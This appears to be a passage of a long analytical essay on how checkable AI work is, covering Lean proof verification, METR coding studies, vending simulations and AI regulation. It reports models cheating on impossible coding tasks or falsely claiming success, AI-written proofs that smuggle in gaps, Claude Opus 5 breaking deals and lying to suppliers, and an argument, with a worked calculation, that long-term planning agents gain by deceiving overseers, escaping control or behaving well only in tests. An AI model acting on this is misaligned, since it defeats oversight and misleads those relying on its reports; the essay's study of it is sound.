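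For the Brazil memo, a model could check the arithmetic, confirm that the market figures match their sources and look for gaps in the reasoning, all in minutes. These checks would filter out many bad memos and save much of the reviewers' work, but they would not show whether Brazilians will buy the product. The firm would still have to wait to find that out, and having more experts would not shorten the wait.

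Delay also makes shared blind spots harder to find. A firm can test its AI checker on payslips by having a clerk review 200 that the checker approved. In the example above, the clerk should find about two mistakes if the errors are independent and about fourteen if the blind spots are shared, so the firm could find out which is the case in an afternoon or two. The same test on 200 market-entry memos would take three years.

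## Software and mathematics, where checks are cheap

Software and mathematics are the best counterexamples to the claim that AI is most valuable where people can't check its work. Software runs banks, hospitals and power grids, and mathematics underlies most of science and engineering, yet much of the work in both fields can be checked quickly. Programmers can test much of what they write in seconds. A mathematician who writes a proof in a suitable computer language can find out within seconds whether it is correct, or within hours if the proof is enormous. By contrast, a firm has to wait years to learn whether it got good advice about Brazil. How strong each counterexample is depends on what the checks miss, and software tests miss far more than proof checkers do.

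### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing precise mathematical definitions, statements and proofs (Taylor, *Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first states that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then *a* + *b* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. They then write the proof, which chooses *k* = *m* + *n* and cites a rule from Mathlib, Lean's main library, to show that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). A small program called the kernel confirms that the rule has this form and that applying it gives exactly what the statement requires. If the user had written *k* = *m* − *n* by mistake, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

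A long proof consists of a very large number of such steps. The kernel checks them the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them, so nobody has to trust the author or follow the reasoning.

People still have to read the statement being proved. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author meant. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

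That mistake would do little harm, because the statement is false and nobody could prove it. Stating too little is worse. If the author had accidentally restricted *n* to multiples of 4, the statement would be true, and Lean would accept a proof of a case that Fermat proved in the seventeenth century. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted "Fermat's Last Theorem" would think the code proved much more than it did.

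The statement also depends on definitions, sometimes a lot of them. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The AI-written statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The mathematician who wrote the post had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the hardest ones. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the AI proved the theorem from them, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

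AI authors also create a risk of cheating. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing the word "sorry", and more cunning tricks can change what a line of code means or slip a theorem past the kernel. The manual therefore puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For these it recommends a tool called comparator:

1. A person writes the statement in a separate file that the AI can't alter.
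2. The tool processes the AI's code in a sealed-off environment and exports the bare proof.
3. Several kernels, which different people wrote independently, check the export.
4. The tool confirms that the theorem and all the definitions it uses match the person's file exactly.

Using several kernels matters because any one may have a bug, and Lean's own kernel has had one that affected its soundness. A model could get a false theorem accepted only if all the kernels shared a flaw or the statement contained a mistake that no reader had noticed.

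### A proof too long to read

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859. As Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to finish.

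Mathematicians knew by the next day that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives four grounds for certifying it. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had built the code on their own machines and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

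Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used the university's computers to run independent checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted the new version after a five-hour run. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about five weeks, compared with 24 years for the original.

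The shorter version saved almost no reading for anyone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true, because both versions prove the same five theorems, stated identically. The theorems also cover a more general form of the hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes clause by clause through the twenty-odd lines that state them. The lines about the general form were new and needed fresh scrutiny. In two of the theorems, for example, changing one "greater than" to "at least" would make the statement false. A number theorist can examine twenty such lines in an afternoon.

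Understanding why the theorem is true takes much longer. Rubinstein used AI models to help write a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Two days after the release, the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen assumptions it did not prove. Mathematicians value a proof partly for ideas they can use elsewhere, and the kernel's check provides none. The delay limits what they can get out of the proof, but it doesn't make the theorem less safe to rely on.

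### What the code covers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems, but only some of the work had gone through a checker. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, which left roughly 400 for people to check by reading. OpenAI withdrew three of these the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. A kernel catches this kind of mistake, as with *m* − *n* in the proof about even numbers. The low withdrawal rate, three out of 722, reflects only the errors that someone found within a day. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

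The other papers have Lean code, but that doesn't guarantee that their main results have been checked either. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had published whatever code it had, and never claimed that the code proved more than it did.

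The same gap appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted a proof that an exotic four-dimensional sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's six papers claim more than this, including that there are infinitely many such spheres. A reader can trust the refutation now and treat the wider claims like those in any new paper.

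This gap is getting easier to close. Taylor offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to turn their own papers into Lean. Here AI makes checking easier, as Cunningham predicted, but an error could still get in through the statement of the theorem. If one model misunderstands a definition and then writes both the paper and the Lean code, the two will agree and both be wrong.

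Checking very large proofs also takes serious computing power. The Xena post describes an examination, requested by Anthropic, of a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The expense is trivial for a result of this importance.

### Why tests are weaker than proofs

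A proof covers every case, unlike a test, which checks only one. A function that adds two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to try them all. Programmers instead test a few dozen cases they expect to cause trouble, such as zero and the largest allowed number. This usually works, because most bugs show up in more than one case, but it can't rule out an error nobody thought to look for.

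Programmers can also prove theorems about programs. Like mathematicians, they have to state the right theorem, and this is often harder for programmers. "The list comes out in order, with nothing added or lost" fully describes what a sorting program should do, but nobody can write an equally complete description of a good photo-sharing app.

Wei uses Instagram as an example of work that is much easier to check than to do, since it took a team of engineers years to write and anyone can see within minutes whether it works. But a visitor can check only the visible parts of the site, not whether it stores passwords safely or whether the next programmer will be able to change the code without breaking it. Those faults may be discovered only after someone breaks into the database, or a year later when a simple change takes a month. Tests also don't show whether users wanted the feature.

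### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR has twice measured the gap between passing tests and satisfying a project's maintainers. The first study was the small 2025 comparison that included the emoji function. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports the second, which was larger and better controlled.

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
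| Coding jobs | 18 | 95 |
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Average size of the human solution | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Reviewers | METR's own researchers | 4 maintainers of the projects |
| Result | None of 15 submissions acceptable as it stood, including 4 that passed the tests | About half of the submissions that passed the tests not acceptable |

The second study used jobs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had adopted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a full score. If they accepted 34% of a model's solutions, for example, the model scored 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored 24 percentage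 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

The opposite error, rejecting acceptable work, was rare. The maintainers reviewed a small sample of failed solutions and found it in only one problem out of 27. Failing tests like these is therefore much more reliable evidence of a solution's quality than passing them.

Some of the rejected solutions were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, or passed the tests without fixing the problem. The worst faults became less common as models improved. Claude 4 Opus had far fewer solutions that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more whose only fault was poor quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved on quality. METR found that scores from maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when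 METR counted only the leading model at each date.

These numbers probably overstate how much of the gap is permanent. Each model submitted its work once, whereas human programmers revise theirs after a reviewer complains. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the faults, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The maintainers also turned down almost a third of the human solutions that their projects had adopted, so what counts as "acceptable" is partly a matter of taste, which no test could capture perfectly.

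OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress among the best models, according to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026). OpenAI blamed flaws in the tests and contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training. METR had a related problem in its 2025 comparison and had to discard several runs in which the model found the human solution online.

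### Cheating on tests

Tests can also lead a model to aim at passing them instead of writing good code. A model that can see the tests might write a program that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers, or it might edit the tests. Developers measure this by setting tasks that can't be done, where the only honest response is to report failure and a pass proves that the model cheated.

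Claude Opus 4.7's 45% rate of attempted cheating comes from coding tasks like these. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues take both figures from the system cards, the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own models. The figures measure different behaviors, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

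People often ask for the impossible without knowing it, for instance by asking an agent to double the speed of a program that is already as fast as it can be. If one job in twenty were impossible as written, a firm that gave 10,000 jobs to a model with the 45% rate could expect about 225 attempts to cheat. The successful ones would be hard to find because they would be among the jobs that passed.

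Hiding the tests from the model is an easy partial remedy. METR did this in 2025, which made it nearly impossible for the model to write code that passed the tests without doing the task, and its researchers found no such code when they read the submissions. A model can still make false reports when the tests are hidden, but a firm can run the tests itself and ignore the report. Neither measure catches faults that the tests don't cover. A proof checker leaves less room for this sort of cheating, because a model that can't prove a theorem ends up without a proof that the kernel accepts.

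### When bad attempts make a task look uncheckable

Whether a kind of work has a good test can also change as models improve. One example is the trial in which 12 OpenAI models tried to reproduce a research experiment from 2018. In the experiment, two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image shows, one for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which decides after seeing only six.

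The oldest model, a version of GPT-3, lost track of the task soon after it started. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders where the hardest parts of the code should have been. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked nearly right but had subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts worked.

The list of 14 requirements became useful once models began to get parts of the task right. In 2023 a researcher could easily have concluded from the first attempts that no automatic check would help. The list had to be detailed to catch errors like the missing minus sign. The program would have run with that error, and a quick look at the code might not have revealed that the debate was no longer a contest.

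Other work that people now call uncheckable may also turn out to be checkable. But the researcher could write 14 requirements because the experiment already existed and its design was public. For a product that nobody has built, part of the difficulty is working out the requirements.

### Choosing what to build or prove

If the hard part of software is deciding what to build, machine-checkable coding may account for little of its value. It isn't possible to divide the value neatly, though, because the decision and the code are each worth little without the other. If a feature that users want is worth *V*, the chance of choosing such a feature is *p* and the chance of building it correctly is *q*, then the expected value is

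$$p \times q \times V$$

Suppose only one idea in five suits users, and an idea that does is worth *V* if coded correctly. Raising the chance of correct code from 50% to 100% doubles the expected value of an idea, from 0.1*V* to 0.2*V*. After that, the firm can gain only by choosing better ideas.

Cheaper coding can also help a firm choose what to build. If each idea has an independent 20% chance of suiting users, a firm that can afford to build ten instead of one has an 89% chance that at least one will succeed. The firm still has to find out which one users like, so this works best where they react quickly. A shop can compare ten checkout pages in a week, but not ten business models.

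In mathematics, people have often chosen the problems long before AI works on them. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and the 372 problems in OpenAI's release were also questions that mathematicians already wanted answered. Software projects keep long lists of faults that users have reported, and the tasks in SWE-bench came from these lists. AI can therefore do much valuable work in both fields while people still choose the goals. This is strong evidence against the necessity version of the claim, at least until the existing problems run out.

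Once AI has worked through the obvious items, more of the remaining value may lie in choosing new ones, as the residue version predicts. So far models seem worse at this. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests of AI systems. One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

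Mathematicians face choices of this kind even when every proof is correct. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's skill at proving theorems but warn that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage. Lean's kernel checks proofs but not how well the library is organised, and a clumsy definition that thousands of later proofs rely on would be hard to replace.

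A good check on the result also doesn't show how the system behaved while producing it, which was Barnett and Gillen's main concern. This is fairly easy to deal with in mathematics. The AI has to deliver only a text, so its developers can shut it off from the outside world while it works. The people who certified the Riemann proof also ran their checks on an inert copy that could not execute hidden code. A coding agent, however, often needs access to a company's files, passwords and live systems, and it can damage them before anyone runs a test, even if the code it delivers is perfect.

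## Running a business and carrying out plans over months

People can test a coding agent's work within minutes, even if the tests miss a lot. When an AI system runs a business for a year, they have to wait a year for the result, which is then hard to interpret. Long plans are therefore among the most likely examples of work that is both very valuable and very hard to check.

### Why long plans are hard to check

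Suppose a baker follows an AI system's plan for a year. The baker hires an assistant in January, raises prices in March, changes flour supplier in June and signs a five-year lease on a second shop in September. By December the business has lost money. The loss may be due to a bad plan, or to a wet summer and a new supermarket next door.

Even without any luck, the loss wouldn't show which decision to blame. If each of *n* decisions adds or subtracts some amount *a*, and luck adds ε, the year's profit is

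$$Y = a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n + \varepsilon$$

The baker observes only *Y* and can't repeat the year with the old prices, whereas a programmer whose code fails a test can change one line and run the test again with everything else the same. Machine-learning researchers call the difficulty of working out which decisions caused a result the credit assignment problem. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's decisions go on affecting stock and cash long after the seller makes them, which makes the problem worse.

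The lease creates a different problem, because even a perfectly accurate check is of little use after a step that nobody can undo. If the baker learns in December that the second shop was a mistake, the baker still has more than four years of rent to pay.

Coding tests give feedback much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that about 1,000 attempts at its tasks could in theory finish in about a day, but in practice they take a week or two because of breakdowns and checks for cheating. The table compares this with the bakery. It assumes that the better of two business advisers raises profit by 10%, and that luck typically moves a firm's yearly profit up or down by 30%. For coding, it assumes that one model passes 60% of its tasks and another passes 50%.

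| | A business plan, followed for a year | Automated coding tests, run for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Finished attempts | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Result of each attempt | One profit figure | Pass or fail, often test by test |
| Repeating an attempt with one change | Impossible | Minutes to hours |
| Attempts needed to identify the better worker | About 280 | About 770 |
| Time needed, at this pace | 280 years | Less than a day |

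The last two rows use the usual statistical standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. A researcher could cut the 280 years to one by recruiting 280 bakeries, but a baker working alone can't. The baker can watch weekly sales instead of waiting for December, but they are only a proxy for how the business is doing. A discount raises sales immediately but may hurt the business later, and a good second shop may lose money until customers find it.

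### Vending-Bench

Researchers can avoid the delay by using simulations, which let them run a simulated year many times. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine for months.

The agent is an ordinary language model in a loop. Software shows the model its recent history, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and reports the result. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It searches for wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and tells a second program to restock. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from prices, weather, the day of the week and the variety of products. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours.

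The score is cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Each model did five runs, and one person did a single run without preparation.

| | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

A single run is a poor guide to a model's performance because results vary between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than o3-mini on average, but it increased its starting money in only three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. A firm that tried each model once could easily have picked the one with lower average earnings.

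Each step was easy. In Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so the machine stayed empty. It announced that the business had closed, and when the daily fee kept coming out of the account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the model's memory filling up. Good performance on short tasks didn't guarantee that a model could keep a simple business going.

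Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy would earn about $63,000.

Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a simulated vending competition between three models in mid-2026, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of the estimate for a strong strategy, though that estimate assumes a machine without rivals. The models could email one another and soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

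None of this shows in the bank balance. Andon Labs learned of it from what the models did and wrote during the year. If a developer used the balance as a training reward, training would reinforce lying whenever it raised profits. The balance also leaves out what broken promises would cost the following year, when real suppliers might refuse to deal with the shop. The simulation therefore measures profit quickly and exactly but provides no such check on conduct.

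Researchers are adding other measures to make up for this. *AutoVend* lists tests that score progress along the way or trace gains and losses to particular actions. This tracing is much easier in a simulation than in a real business, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulated customers and suppliers match real ones.

### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tested a model in a real shop. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

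The second phase went better. Anthropic reports that by December 2025 newer models had largely eliminated the losing weeks and the business had expanded to New York and London. But the sums were small. According to one internal message, the business had made $2,649 in revenue towards a quarterly target of $15,000. Project Vend is useful evidence about how such a business fails, but it doesn't show that AI-run businesses are worth much yet.

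It is also hard to tell what caused the improvement, even though the business is only the size of a few fridges and has detailed records of what its managers wrote. This is the same credit assignment problem the baker had. Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools during overlapping periods, while its employees grew tired of haggling. It gives much of the credit to procedures that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. It is more doubtful about the "CEO", a second agent called Seymour Cash that set targets and approved financial decisions, and suspects that the shop may have made money in spite of it. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

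Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same blind spots. Catalini and colleagues predicted this weakness in AI checkers. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead with 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee read the plan and pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The financial result would have been a poor way to find this mistake, because the contract might have been profitable.

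Before the outcome of a long plan is known, people can check whether each step is legal, affordable and based on correct facts. Anthropic also kept control of the steps that were hardest to undo, because Claudius had no access to a payment system and had to go through a person for every purchase.

### Advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya

Most firms will probably use AI as an adviser before they let it run anything, which leaves the owner to judge the advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested such an adviser in a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. They randomly chose who would get a business assistant built on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, then compared revenues and profits between the two groups.

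The assistant had no detectable effect on average, but the results were opposite for weaker and stronger businesses. In the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, people whose businesses had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were equally large, the average effect would be a gain of about 2.5%, which is probably too small for a trial of this size to detect.

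The groups seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow. The assistant probably gave both groups a mix of helpful and harmful suggestions, and the stronger entrepreneurs chose better ones. Or the same suggestion may have suited one business and not another, and the weaker entrepreneurs failed to see that it didn't fit theirs. Advertising, for example, might be profitable for a shop with popular products and waste money for a shop without them. Either way, a difference of about 25 percentage points seems to have come from what users did with similar advice.

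This is good evidence for the danger version of the claim, though on a small scale. The people who most needed help appear to have been the least able to check it. A beginner who accepts a bad coding suggestion may see a test fail within seconds, but a shopkeeper whose income falls by 10% over five months gets no such clear sign that the advice was bad, because many other things could have caused the fall.

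The results give less support to the claim that the valuable uses are the ones nobody can check. The entrepreneurs who seem to have gained were those who could tell which advice to use, so the value here depended on someone being able to check it. The trial also shows that researchers can measure an adviser's overall effect even when nobody can verify individual pieces of advice. But they needed hundreds of businesses and several months, and an AI company may well have replaced its model by the time such a trial ends.

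### METR's time horizons

Progress in AI is often measured by the length of the tasks that models can finish, but this may not show how soon they could carry out plans lasting months. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model itself usually spends much less time on such a task than the expert does.

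METR gives a model several attempts at each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours. The model should then complete 80% of 10-hour tasks, half of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

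The length of tasks that AI models can finish, measured by the time a person would need, has grown very fast. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would handle tasks of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published new results on 20 November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so models would reach year-long tasks in about 20 months if the trend continued.

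However, long time horizons are hard to measure. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. Timing a person on a year-long task would take a year. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

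How fast AI time horizons are growing is better established than the length of any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every change to the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the times humans take to do the tasks could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. But a doubling may not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

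The choice of tasks matters more for business plans. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. They include all the necessary information and clear criteria that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and when people, rather than tests, judged their code. Similarly, models in the November tests were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

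Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on how Naam converted the benchmark scores. Still, a model that can finish a week of well-defined programming may be unreliable at a day of ordinary office work, and a year-long horizon on METR's tasks would not mean that a model could run a bakery for a year.

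### Pursuing outcomes or delivering services

The shop experiments also bear on whether the most valuable work requires AI that is hard to oversee. In their 2024 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Gillen argue that it does, because a system could find something like a cure for cancer only by pursuing that outcome and working out for itself how to reach it. Rules and human approvals can also be obstacles to a system's goal, so the better it is at getting around obstacles that nobody foresaw, the harder it may be to ensure that it doesn't get around the rules and approvals too.

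Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the opposing case that people can get even superhuman work from a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. One system might design a molecule, another might predict its side effects and a third might look for faults in both results. Planning can be a service too. Some systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose one and supervise how other systems carry it out. The collection could do very ambitious work without any one system pursuing a goal for years.

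Claude Opus 5's conduct in the vending competition fits Barnett and Gillen's account. The model had a target and rivals to beat, and the most profitable way to beat them included breaking promises, which nobody had asked it to do. Project Vend gives more support to Drexler. Claudius improved when Anthropic made it follow procedures, and handing custom merchandise to a separate agent with its own tools also helped. Adding a CEO with sales targets to push for results seems to have achieved little.

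Neither experiment can settle the argument, because selling snacks is neither new nor very hard. Ordinary stock-control software can reorder drinks when a shelf runs low, without an agent that pursues profit. Barnett and Gillen's claim is about work whose parts nobody knows beforehand. METR's definition of a long task reflects the same difficulty, since it includes only tasks that are hard to split up, such as fixing a complex system when each repair reveals a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Drexler's approach works best on jobs that people can divide, and it isn't clear how much of the most valuable research is like that.

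Human supervision also takes time, and how much depends on what people supervise. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained an average of about $1,700 in up to 2,000 messages. If a person spent a minute approving each of 2,000 messages, it would take 33 hours and, at $50 an hour, use up almost the entire gain. If only one message in 40 committed money, approving just those would take 50 minutes and cost about $42. Developers can also train models on people's approval of single steps, though it is unclear whether people can recognise a good step.

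Drexler's proposal deals mainly with how the AI behaves and does less to show whether a plan is good. An AI system that writes the memo on entering Brazil and then stops is a bounded service, so it can't break agreements with suppliers over the next three years. But the directors still can't tell whether its advice is right, however many competing memos they order.

### Testing agents that plan far ahead

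If some work does require agents that pursue goals over long periods, the natural safeguard, testing them before release, may not be enough. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such testing will fail as a safeguard for sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", which choose plans by how well they expect the plans to serve a goal over a long time.

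Their argument starts from incentives. People who can switch an agent off or change its instructions may stop it from reaching its goal, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to deceive them or escape their control. A simple calculation shows why the length of the plan matters. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of days under human control, and could succeed on 99% after spending 30 days doing nothing but escaping it. Ignoring the risk of getting caught, escape pays when

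$$0.99\,(T - 30) > 0.80\,T$$

where *T* is the number of days that the agent plans for. This holds only when *T* is more than about 156 days. An agent that cares about the next month would gain nothing by escaping, whereas one that plans for several years would gain a lot.

A safety test that gives an agent a real opportunity to escape is dangerous, because an agent that escapes may do the harm the test was meant to prevent. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may notice, behave well during the test and behave differently later, which would make the result uninformative. A fake opportunity is useful only while the test's designers can fool the agent, and that gets harder as agents become more capable.

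Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require developers to report relevant work to the authorities. Regulators normally ask companies to show that a product has passed its tests, but this proposal would restrict these agents because no test could show that they were safe.

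One objection is that tests can reveal danger even when they can't prove safety. Opus 5 broke its agreements in a simulation, so Andon Labs learned something important about the model without any real business being harmed. Cohen and colleagues could reply that this only supports testing today's models, because a more capable agent might have recognised the simulation and kept its agreements. Passing a test would then become weaker evidence of safety as agents improved, though failing one would still be informative.

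It is also hard to define which systems the ban would cover. If testing can't identify a dangerous agent, regulators need some other sign, such as the computing power used to train it. Any such threshold is a proxy, and it may become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computing power. Agents can also be assembled from models that already exist. Backlund and Petersson made the Vending-Bench agent by adding a loop, a notepad and some tools to a general-purpose language model. Someone other than the developer could similarly turn a model built for ordinary conversation into a planning agent at little cost. A rule about what developers may build would therefore either cover many ordinary models or miss agents that people assemble afterwards.

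*Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, suggests instead measuring the sequences of actions an agent takes autonomously. Regulators could assess these without observing the agent's effects on the world. A rule based on this measure could allow a very capable planner whose user approves each major step, and restrict a less capable agent that runs unsupervised for months. It would be easier to apply to Claudius than a test of whether the model is "sufficiently capable". But even a short sequence of actions can do great harm, and user approval provides little protection if users don't understand the steps they approve.

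How much society would lose by banning the most capable long-term planners depends largely on whether Drexler is right. If AI companies can deliver most valuable work as bounded services, society would lose little. If Barnett and Gillen are right, a ban could rule out some of the most valuable scientific work, at least until someone finds a way to make such agents safe. They would probably accept that loss, because they think those agents are likely to cause a catastrophe without fundamental advances in safety.

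## Emotional support and personal advice

Judgment about people is another ability that is supposedly both very valuable in AI and very hard to check. People mostly use it when they talk to AI about their own feelings, relationships and decisions. A business can at least check the advice it gets against its yearly profit or loss, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband has no such figure, and asking her whether the conversation helped is a poor substitute.

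### How common these conversations are

Estimates of how much people use AI for emotional support depend on what researchers count. A Harvard Business Review article named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. In the newsletter forklightning, a researcher who co-wrote a large study of ChatGPT use objects that the article relied on posts in online forums. In ChatGPT usage data, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, less than half the share of computer programming.

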